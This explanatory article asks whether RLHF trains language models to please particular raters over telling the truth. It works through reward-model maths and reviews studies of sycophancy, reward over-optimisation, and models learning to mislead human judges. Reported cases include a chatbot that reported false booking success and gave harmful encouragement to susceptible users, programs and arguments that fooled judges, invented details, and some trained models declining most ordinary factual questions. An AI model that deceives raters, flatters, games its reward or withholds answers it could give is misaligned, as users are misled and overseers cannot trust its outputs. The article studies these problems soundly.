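# Does training on human approval teach a model to persuade particular raters rather than tell the truth?

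## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a rule that separates good outputs from bad. For example, no program can check whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, but most people can pick the better of two. RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal for the model.

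A rater is a person whose judgements of a model's outputs are used to train it, and the rater pool is all the raters for one training run. Raters' approval often matches correctness, but not always. A rater may approve of an answer because it is correct, because it has qualities that appeal to nearly everyone, or because it appeals to that rater in particular. How far training on approval teaches a model to appeal to particular raters is an open question. A developer could limit this effect by changing who the raters are and how many there are, but that would do little about qualities that mislead everyone.

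### From a prompt to an updated model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out what became the standard procedure for training a model on human ratings, and used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure starts with a prompt, the text that a person sends to a model, such as "My blood pressure monitor has shown 150 over 95 all week. Do I need to do anything?"

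The researchers began with a model that could only continue text. They trained it on about 13,000 examples to imitate good answers written by contractors, so that it would answer the blood pressure question instead of, say, adding similar questions. The model then generated several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, so ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. For example, a contractor might prefer answer A, which says that readings this high, day after day, count as high blood pressure and call for a visit to the doctor, over answer B, which says they are nothing to worry about.

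People cannot judge every output that a training run produces, so a reward model stands in for them. A reward model is a second model that predicts human judgements: it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the score. In the usual form, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B:

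P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores for A and B give a 50% probability that the rater chooses A, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. With A one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

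The formula has no term for the rater. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A and 30 prefer B, the average penalty is smallest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, a single number that combines both groups' preferences. A reward model of this kind can learn that an answer suits one sort of person only if the prompt contains some clue about who is judging.

In the last step, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The model answered them, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty kept the updated model close to its starting point, because a model optimized too strongly for the score can produce answers that score well for bad reasons. Asked about 150 over 95, the updated model should now produce something like answer A more often. Developers can then collect new comparisons of its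 outputs and repeat the process.

Later systems add other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes updating ChatGPT by the same loop, but with rewards that also reflected whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. In mathematics and code, developers can reward a model for passing an automatic check. Other language models now supply some of the comparisons. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact balance between human and AI judgements, though Lambert reports that these companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

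Two other ways of using the same judgements come up often. Best-of-n selection leaves the model as it is: the model generates n candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one goes forward. With n at 16, the reader gets the answer that the reward model likes best out of sixteen, including whatever the reward model likes for the wrong reasons. Preference fine-tuning, in the narrow sense, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of answers of which a person preferred one. The best-known version, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. (Lambert uses "preference fine-tuning" more broadly, for RLHF as well.)

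### What paid raters and users can check

Some raters are paid to judge a model's outputs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. An employer can watch for carelessness and look for expertise. Google's contractor GlobalLogic, for instance, divides its raters into generalists and "super raters", some with doctorates in physics, according to a Guardian article republished as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

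What a paid rater mostly lacks is time, along with knowledge of the person who asked. Contractors grading Google's earlier chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, by a Bloomberg account that Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays. Google's guidelines told them: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example in its training documents concerned the dosage of a medicine. (Google has since said, in the Guardian article, that such ratings help it to measure its systems and do not directly affect its models.)

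Light fact-checking was also normal in research. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic told its crowdworkers to reward only helpful and honest answers but did not expect them to verify much, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. In one experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), crowd workers were told not to check facts against outside sources. That experiment is a good test of what people approve of unaided, but it is a poor guide to how a careful expert would rate answers.

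Users rate answers to their own questions, for example by pressing a thumbs-up or by choosing between two replies that ChatGPT occasionally shows side by side. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of such replies because they know what they meant and often know the subject. But users have no obligation to the company and may click at random. A company can't catch careless users by inserting test questions with known answers, as an employer can with contractors, because users decide what to ask.

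Few users rate anything, and those who do are reacting to particular moments. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta on the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. About one message in a thousand received a heart, often when a conversation was ending warmly. Users also see only what appears on the screen. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a travel assistant whose booking tool failed out of the user's sight. The assistant could report success and receive approval before the user found out. Someone who approves and follows bad advice about blood pressure may not learn that it was bad until years later.

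In assessing whether a model learns to play to a particular rater, it matters more who wrote the prompt than whether the rater was paid. Users always judge answers to their own prompts, and paid raters sometimes do. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had submitted, while Anthropic's crowdworkers held their own conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used both arrangements with the same 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. They judged answers to set prompts and then to prompts they wrote themselves, following their own opinions throughout instead of a rulebook.

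When the same person writes a prompt and rates the answer, the prompt's spelling, vocabulary, stated worries and political asides can all help predict what the rater will like, and training can teach the model to link such cues to answers that please people who write that way. If a stranger rates the answer instead, the cues describe someone other than the rater. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the customer wanted, however, so a conscientious contractor might still reward an answer for suiting the customer's views. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, with raising the question of whether to keep the two roles separate to guard against sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy). Lambert adds that long conversations become impractical if someone else must judge each reply before the writer can continue.

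### Three answers to one question

Now suppose the rater writes the blood pressure prompt and adds, "I don't trust the pills that doctors hand out." The model produces three answers.

The correct answer says that a week of such readings points to high blood pressure, that a doctor should confirm it, and that treatment may include medicine and changes to diet and exercise. The authoritative answer says in confident clinical language that current guidance treats anything below 160 over 100 as normal variation in adults. That is false, but it would sound right to most people without medical training. The echoing answer praises the rater for seeing through the drug companies and promises that garlic and hibiscus tea will lower the pressure without tablets. A rater who trusts doctors would probably reject it at once.

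The authoritative answer has shared appeal, which raises approval from nearly all raters. The echoing answer has rater-specific appeal, which raises approval from only some raters. Neither kind of appeal makes an answer more correct. If this rater prefers either answer to the correct one, the comparison enters the data as a preference for a false answer.

Lay raters can trust a doubtful answer as much as a doctor's. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave members of the public answers to real medical questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Participants guessed the source correctly about half the time, no better than chance. A panel of four physicians had doubted the accuracy of some AI answers, but participants rated these about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers and said they were inclined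 to follow them. Nobody had tailored the answers to particular people, so whatever made them convincing worked on a general audience.

There are three views of what a model learns from such raters through RLHF. The most hopeful is that approval mostly tracks quality, because raters' mistakes largely cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, while their preference for correct answers is consistent. Results from InstructGPT, which was trained from GPT-3, support this view. Ouyang and colleagues found that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a benchmark of truthfulness. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Truthfulness improved even though the contractors had prioritised helpfulness over truthfulness during training.

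Others suspect that models mostly learn shared appeal. A reward model that pools many people's judgements will keep what most of them like, and it may learn to reward a confident tone more easily than accurate medical advice. When Han and colleagues gave the heart-emoji score too much weight, their model began closing messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", whatever users had asked. Another InstructGPT result fits both this view and the hopeful one. The researchers divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of contractors in the excluded group with 69.6%. Most of what they had learned therefore applied to other people too, whether it was quality or shared appeal. But these contractors had passed the same screening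 and mostly judged strangers' prompts, so the reward models had little to learn about individual raters.

The most worrying possibility is that a model could learn to persuade particular raters. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it to those users while still giving the rest sound advice. This shows that training can produce such a strategy when cues identify the susceptible users. The study doesn't establish how much reward the strategy would get from real people, because the researchers wrote both the susceptibility and the cues that revealed it into the simulated users.

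The three views can each be partly true of one model, and what matters is the proportions.

### Why political persuasion bears on this, and how to read the results

Companies publish little about how their raters' judgements differ from person to person, but researchers on political persuasion have studied a closely related problem for years. A campaign can send everybody the same message or tailor it to what it knows about each recipient. The difference in effect between the best generic message and the tailored one measures how much knowing the recipient adds. A model would gain the same advantage by moving from answers that appeal to raters in general to answers that appeal to a particular rater. Politics should also suit tailoring, since people disagree sharply and their disagreements follow traits that a campaign can look up.

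The comparison with political campaigns is inexact in some ways. A political message has to change someone's mind, whereas an answer that echoes a rater only has to agree with what the rater already believes. That is surely easier, so persuasion experiments could understate how much a model stands to gain. Training can also try many thousands of answers, while a campaign chooses among a handful of messages. But a model often has only one paragraph from a stranger to go on, while a campaign may have a file on each voter.

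Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments, which assign treatments by chance. This makes the groups alike on average in everything but the treatment, so a difference in outcome beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the treatment. Han and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned Meta's users to three versions of the chatbot and counted the hearts.

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. InstructGPT's fall from 41% to 21% in made-up material is a drop of 20 percentage points, but also a drop of about 49%, since 20 is roughly half of 41. The two figures can differ greatly. The version of Meta's chatbot with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline version. If the baseline rate was about 0.1%, the rate Han and colleagues give for messages in general, the rise was less than 0.03 percentage points.

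Researchers often report differences in ratings in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. In one experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants rated how well they understood each medical answer, from 1 to 5. The AI answers of doubtful accuracy averaged 4.56 with a standard deviation of 0.62, and the doctors' answers averaged 4.32 with a standard deviation of 0.83. The gap of 0.24 points is about a third of a typical standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a score from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile.

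## Correctness, shared appeal and rater-specific appeal

A simple equation keeps apart the reasons why a rater might approve of an answer:

approval = T + S + G + noise

T is what the answer gains from being correct, S is its shared appeal, and G is its appeal to one particular rater. All three are measured in points of approval above or below the average answer to the same prompt. T and S are the same for every rater, while G varies from rater to rater and, by definition, averages zero over everybody. If people on average enjoy reading that garlic lowers blood pressure, that average enjoyment is part of S, and G is each person's difference from it.

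Noise is the part of a rating that would change if the same rater judged the same answer on another day. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites work suggesting that some of the variation in people's feedback is noise. It also cites studies in which people, or models imitating them, favoured longer answers, overestimated how factual assertive answers were and preferred answers that agreed with the user. Length and assertiveness mostly add to shared appeal (S). Agreement adds to rater-specific appeal (G), because an answer that agrees with one user contradicts another.

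A model can increase G without doing harm, for example by learning which people like bullet points and which dislike them. Some differences between readers belong to T instead. If someone with kidney disease needs different advice about blood pressure, an answer that gives it gains in T because it is more correct for that person.

G covers only differences between raters that can change which answer a rater prefers, so it also excludes how generously a rater marks overall. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a separate correction for each of 1,394 raters, based on how high they marked and how widely they spread their marks. This cut the error in predicting their scores by 8.58% compared with using one correction for everybody. But the model picked the rater's preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs with either method, because shifting or stretching all of one rater's marks doesn't change their order.

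### Selecting the best of several answers

Suppose first that T, S and G are independent and normally distributed. A model writes n answers to a prompt. A reward model that measures T and S exactly, but has no information about the rater, selects the answer with the highest T + S.

The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add. So T + S follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = √(var(T) + var(S)). Let E(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of n answers then beats the average answer by E(n) × σ. A formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives

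E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the probability density of one draw at x, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the probability that the other n − 1 draws are all lower. The factor n is included because any of the n draws could be the highest. E(2) is 0.56, E(4) is 1.03, E(8) is 1.42, E(16) is 1.77 and E(32) is 2.07. The gain grows more slowly as n increases, and it takes roughly 3,000 answers to double the gain from 16.

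How much of the gain is correctness? Selection depends only on the total, so a winning answer with a total of 2 has the same make-up, on average, as any other answer with a total of 2. When the parts are independent and normal, each accounts on average for a share of the total equal to its share of the variance. Correctness therefore rises by

E(n) × σ × var(T)/σ² = E(n) × var(T)/σ

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same rule for a true reward mixed with independent noise.

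Suppose the standard deviations of T, S and G are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so the variances are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, and n is 16. These values are illustrative; realistic ones have to come from experiments. If the reward model has no information about the rater, it selects on T + S, and σ is √1.64, or 1.281. Approval rises by 1.766 × 1.281 = 2.26, and correctness by 2.26/1.64 = 1.38. If the reward model also predicts G perfectly, it selects on T + S + G, and σ is √1.89, or 1.375. Approval then rises by 2.43, and correctness by 2.43/1.89 = 1.28.

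| Score used for selection | Rise in reader's approval | Rise in T | Rise in S | Rise in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 0 |
| T + S | 2.26 | 1.38 | 0.88 | 0 |
| T + S + G | 2.43 | 1.28 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

Perfect knowledge of the rater raises approval by 0.17 and reduces the gain in correctness by 0.09, both about 7%. Approval rises by less than G does because selecting for G lowers T and S. Shared appeal reduces the gain in correctness by 0.39 compared with selecting on T alone, about four times the further reduction from rater-specific appeal. Correctness still rises in every row, so under these assumptions training on approval always makes answers more correct, though less than selecting on T alone would.

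The shares do not depend on n, and they carry over to exponential tilting, an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Tilting multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(b × score), where b sets the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. When the parts of the score are independent and normally distributed, this raises the average of each part by b times its variance, so each part's share of the gain stays the same.

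*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers evidence that real reward optimisation behaves much like choosing among normal draws. It proves that the gain can't exceed σ√(2K), where K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of answers have moved from the old ones. Best-of-16 selection has a K of about 1.84, which gives a ceiling of 1.92σ, close to its actual gain of 1.77σ. A second ceiling rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. The researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges, and the best gain they could achieve followed the predicted curve closely. More data and more optimisation both increase the gain, but with steeply diminishing returns.

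### Fitting the panel and tailoring to the reader

Rater-specific appeal can enter training through the choice of panel or through clues about the reader.

Suppose first that a panel of m raters judges every answer and the reward model learns their average. Averaging leaves T and S unchanged, but the raters' values of G partly cancel. If those values are independent, their sum has variance m × var(G). Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², so the average has variance var(G)/m. Training can exploit this remaining variation, and will favour answers that happen to suit these m people more than they suit others.

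In the worked example, selecting answers to please a single rater raises that rater's approval by 2.43 and everyone else's by 2.11, compared with 2.26 for everyone else if the rater's quirks had not affected the selection. With five raters, average approval rises by 2.30 on the panel and 2.23 outside it. With forty, the figures are 2.27 and 2.26, so the gap nearly disappears. OpenAI had about forty contractors for InstructGPT, which is consistent with its reward models predicting the preferences of contractors they hadn't been trained on nearly as well as those of contractors they had.

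The division by m is a standard result in measurement theory, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much one annotator can change a small panel's ranking. Three annotators rated the emojis that several language models had produced for a set of sentences. With all three included, Gemma-3-27B ranked first and Claude 3 Haiku third. Leaving out one annotator moved Claude 3 Haiku to first, and leaving out another moved it to last. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in ratings, so a small change was enough to reorder them.

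A panel is effectively smaller than its headcount when its members divide the work unevenly or resemble each other. If one rater supplies half the comparisons and 39 others share the rest equally, the quirks cancel only about as well as they would among four equal raters. If the values of G for any two panel members have correlation r, the variance of the average is var(G) × (r + (1 − r)/m). With r at 0.2, the panel never does better than five independent raters, however many people join it.

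*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) studied datasets in which crowdworkers had written test examples for language models. A model could often predict which of the most productive workers had written an example, and models trained without a given worker's examples did not generalize to those examples. The workers were writing, not rating, but the experiment shows that a model can learn the habits of the few people who supply most of its data.

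However, a larger panel does not stop a model from tailoring its answers at run time. Suppose half of all raters distrust doctors and half trust them, and the echoing answer about garlic and hibiscus tea gains one point with the distrustful half and loses one with the others. Its G is zero when averaged over all raters. But if raters write their own prompts, a complaint about pills reveals which half a rater belongs to, and the trained model can give the echoing answer only to raters who will like it. Doubling the number of raters only doubles the examples from which the model can learn which remarks go with which preferences.

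Sycophancy is the clearest case. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) focuses on prompts that signal a user's false belief, which lets the model tailor its answer to that user. The rule "agree with whoever is asking" works on nearly everybody, but each answer it produces pleases only people on one side. Averaging over raters can therefore remove the appeal of any one opinion without removing the rule. Hiding the cues would remove the rule, because a model with no information about the reader can win approval only through T + S.

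Neither remedy reduces shared appeal. A panel of a thousand people without medical training would approve of the authoritative-sounding but wrong answer about blood pressure as readily as a panel of ten, and the model needs no information about the reader to produce it. The answer loses its advantage only if raters can spot the error.

Mixing preferences from people who disagree can push a reward model towards shared appeal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models, reports that combining pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the models superficial features such as text format. When the preferences cancel out, the answer's layout may be the only consistent feature left to learn.

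### Predicting a rater imperfectly

A real model can only estimate G, using a paragraph of text to predict what the reader will like. Let ρ be the correlation between this estimate and the true G. If the reward model shrinks the estimate according to how unreliable it is, the estimate has variance ρ² × var(G). The selected score then has variance var(T) + var(S) + ρ² × var(G), and approval still rises by E(n) times that score's standard deviation.

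Because the advantage of a guess about the reader depends on the square of ρ, weak guesses help very little. With ρ at 0.5, approval in the worked example rises by 2.30 and correctness by 1.35, which is about a quarter of the advantage of perfect knowledge. With ρ at 0.3, the model gets about a tenth of it. If the reward model used a guess with ρ at 0.5 without shrinking it to allow for error, approval would rise by only 2.05 and correctness by 1.09, and a developer would do better to ignore the reader altogether.

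Current reward models seem to be weak judges of individual taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of answers in which one met a particular user's criteria and the other deliberately avoided them. No reward model picked the right answer in more than 75.94% of pairs in any subject area, where guessing would give 50%. Even that figure overstates how well they predict G. In the main test the models received no information about the user, and human annotators had scored the rejected answers somewhat lower for general quality, so part of the models' success came from telling better answers from worse ones. Giving standard reward models a raw profile of the user made them less accurate.

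*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between predicted and human ratings of personalised answers. We cannot simply use this figure as an estimate of ρ, because those ratings reflect pooled human judgements of the whole answer, not one reader's departure from the average. But if ρ were close to 0.3, tailoring would add very little on average.

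A small average benefit from tailoring, however, does not rule out a large effect on a few gameable raters. In the worked example, G had a standard deviation of 0.5 for every rater. The average variance would be the same if G had a standard deviation of 3.54 for 2% of raters and zero for the rest. A model that recognised the 2% could raise their approval by 6.6 points, while the correctness of the answers they received would rise by only 0.47 instead of 1.38. Average approval across all raters would rise by 2.35, less than the 2.43 from tailoring when the standard deviation is 0.5 for everyone. Williams and colleagues saw this pattern in their chatbot, which singled out a few susceptible simulated users.

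### Linked parts and heavy tails

The parts of approval need not be independent. A careful writer may be both more accurate and more pleasant to read, which would link T and S positively, while comforting falsehoods link them negatively. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) worked out the case of normal distributions in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. If a is the variance of the true goal, b is the variance of everything else in the score, and c is the covariance between the two (their correlation times both standard deviations), then under strong selection the goal's share of the score is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), rather than the a/(a + b) of the independent case.

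With T and S from the worked example and a correlation of 0.5, c is 0.4 and correctness makes up 57% of the gain, down from 61%. But correctness rises by 1.58 instead of 1.38, because positively correlated parts spread the scores more widely, which gives selection a larger effect. With a correlation of −0.5, correctness makes up 71% of the gain but rises by only 1.16. So a higher share of correctness in the gain does not mean more correct answers.

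Selection makes answers less correct only if a + c is negative. This requires appeal to vary more than correctness among the candidate answers and to have a strong negative correlation with it. That seems unlikely on most questions, but it might well happen on questions where the truth is unwelcome.

Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, do more damage. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that adds 20 points of approval and is unrelated to correctness. Among sixteen answers, the trick appears less than 2% of the time, and correctness rises by 1.36, nearly as much as before. Among a thousand answers, it appears 63% of the time, and whenever it does, an answer containing it gets the highest approval and is selected. The average rise in correctness falls to about 1.07, but approval rises so much that a developer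 who looked only at approval would think the selection had worked very well.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general version. If the error in a reward is heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to its starting point and becoming no more useful. The usual penalty for moving away from that point therefore doesn't guarantee against this. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, more optimisation keeps improving the model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines whether too much optimisation is merely useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and large errors coincide with low values of the goal, so optimisation drives the goal to its minimum.

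To see whether the tails are heavy in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two open reward models. The scores were consistent with light tails, and close to a bell curve in the most realistic test. That is reassuring about typical answers, but a sample of 16,000 reveals little about tricks that turn up once in a million answers, and training can find such tricks because it builds on whatever has scored well so far. The researchers also doubt that error and quality are independent in real systems.

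### Over-optimised reward models

So far, the reward model's only flaw has been that it lacks some information about the rater. Real reward models also make other errors, and training exploits those too. Over-optimisation occurs when further training or selection raises the reward model's score while the quality it is meant to measure declines. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it similarly for best-of-n selection: past some threshold, stronger selection lowers the true reward while the measured reward keeps rising.

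To study this cheaply, researchers usually replace human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They train smaller reward models on its labels, optimise a language model for a smaller model's score, and track how the gold score changes. A gold model trained on human approval already rewards shared appeal. These experiments therefore measure how far training exploits the smaller model's errors, but mostly miss how far it exploits raters' weaknesses, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledged.

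Gao and colleagues set the pattern for later studies in 2022, using a reward model from the InstructGPT work as the gold standard. As optimisation against a proxy reward model continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n selection with n as high as 60,000. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and so peaked at d = α/(2β). Independent normal errors in the proxy would only slow the improvement, so they can't produce this fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attributed it to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also lessened the decline.

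Fresh human comparisons should help with unfamiliar answers, and Gao and colleagues calculated that repeated rounds would reduce the damage from β, but not the steady loss to independent errors, which α captures. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) later tried four rounds with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, most when each new reward model was trained on all the data collected so far. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained at the end. More rounds would not remove shared appeal either, since new comparisons from the same sort of raters contain the same S.

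Recent work also finds the problem in newer systems, though gold reward does not always collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small language models for 600 steps and compared the gains in the reward model's score and the gold score. Gold reward levelled off instead of falling, but by the end 41% to 66% of the gain in the reward model's score was not matched by a gain in gold reward. In one run the unmatched share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. That share would have stayed constant if the parts were independent and normally distributed. The worked example is therefore a fair guide to moderate optimisation but understates the problem in prolonged training.

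Some developers have replaced a general judgement of quality with a rubric, a checklist of criteria that a model applies to each answer, but this does not solve the problem. In a medical test in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score that training was maximising rose to 72%. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its untrained version on the rubric but lost to it when strong AI judges compared the answers as a whole. The judges had applied the rubric correctly, but it rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness and factual drift.

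Accuracy on ordinary test pairs is a poor guide to these failures. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), success depends on whether the reward model can rank the very best answers, because optimisation pushes the language model towards them. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on the same pool of preferences and matched them at 79.8% accuracy. Language models trained against one invented details about non-existent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against the other did so in 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

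These language models had learned the quirks of one judge, which is rater-specific appeal with only one rater. But the judge was a program that could score hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than any person could. Training also did not worsen every weakness, since sycophancy stayed roughly the same. The reward models gave answers that echoed a user's mistake about the same score as answers that did not, but human raters may respond more to agreement.

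## When approval rises and correctness does not

The experiments on over-optimised reward models used a program as the judge, so they can't show whether people approve of worse answers after a model trains on their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and reported that RLHF made models' mistakes more convincing without making the models more accurate. Other researchers later found faults in the training that probably explain much of the result.

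### Human judges before and after training

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for it. APPS is a collection of programming problems, each supplied with an average of 34 tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

For the reading task, the researchers trained the same starting model separately against two reward models. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. For programming there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This resembled how people judged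 programs in a pilot study, where they checked each one with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test rule, 0.63 with one another and only 0.49 with true correctness.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per answer. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The human study took about 150 hours.

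| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges took for correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points in reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. The researchers calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which problems it failed. After training with the task-specific reward, judges were wrong about the reading answers more than half the time.

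The judges checked the trained model's work just as carefully. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some arguments switched sides halfway through. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made errors harder to find by reading. One passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

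As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Faults in the training

Other researchers later examined the published code and found that the reward models in the reading experiment received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, which contained most of the information needed to answer the question. The reward models could therefore reward an argument that sounded right, but they had no way to check whether it was correct. An appendix to the paper lists these inputs, but the paper does not discuss the missing passage.

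The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage, while the average passage had about 5,000. The critics tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on both the full and the shortened passages. With the full passage, it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. It rated the shortened passage as insufficient to settle the answer for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. A model without the necessary text can do little except guess and then defend the guess. When the critics repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

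The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

They reran only one of the three cases, the reading task with the general reward model. With the original settings, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most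 of the improvement, while the newer model or the new instructions were enough to stop the decline.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes more convincing than before. If the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, wrong answers would still fall from 51% to 28% of the total. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would therefore fall from about 24% to 20%. People would be misled slightly less often, but they would catch a smaller share of the model's mistakes.

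In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, meant to simulate weak supervision, since people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article. They still called the deception unintended, because they had not instructed the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it, but they accepted that intention is a matter of degree. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies outside the leading laboratories may lack the computing power to avoid this. They also pointed out that judges in earlier QuALITY experiments had worked without the passage.

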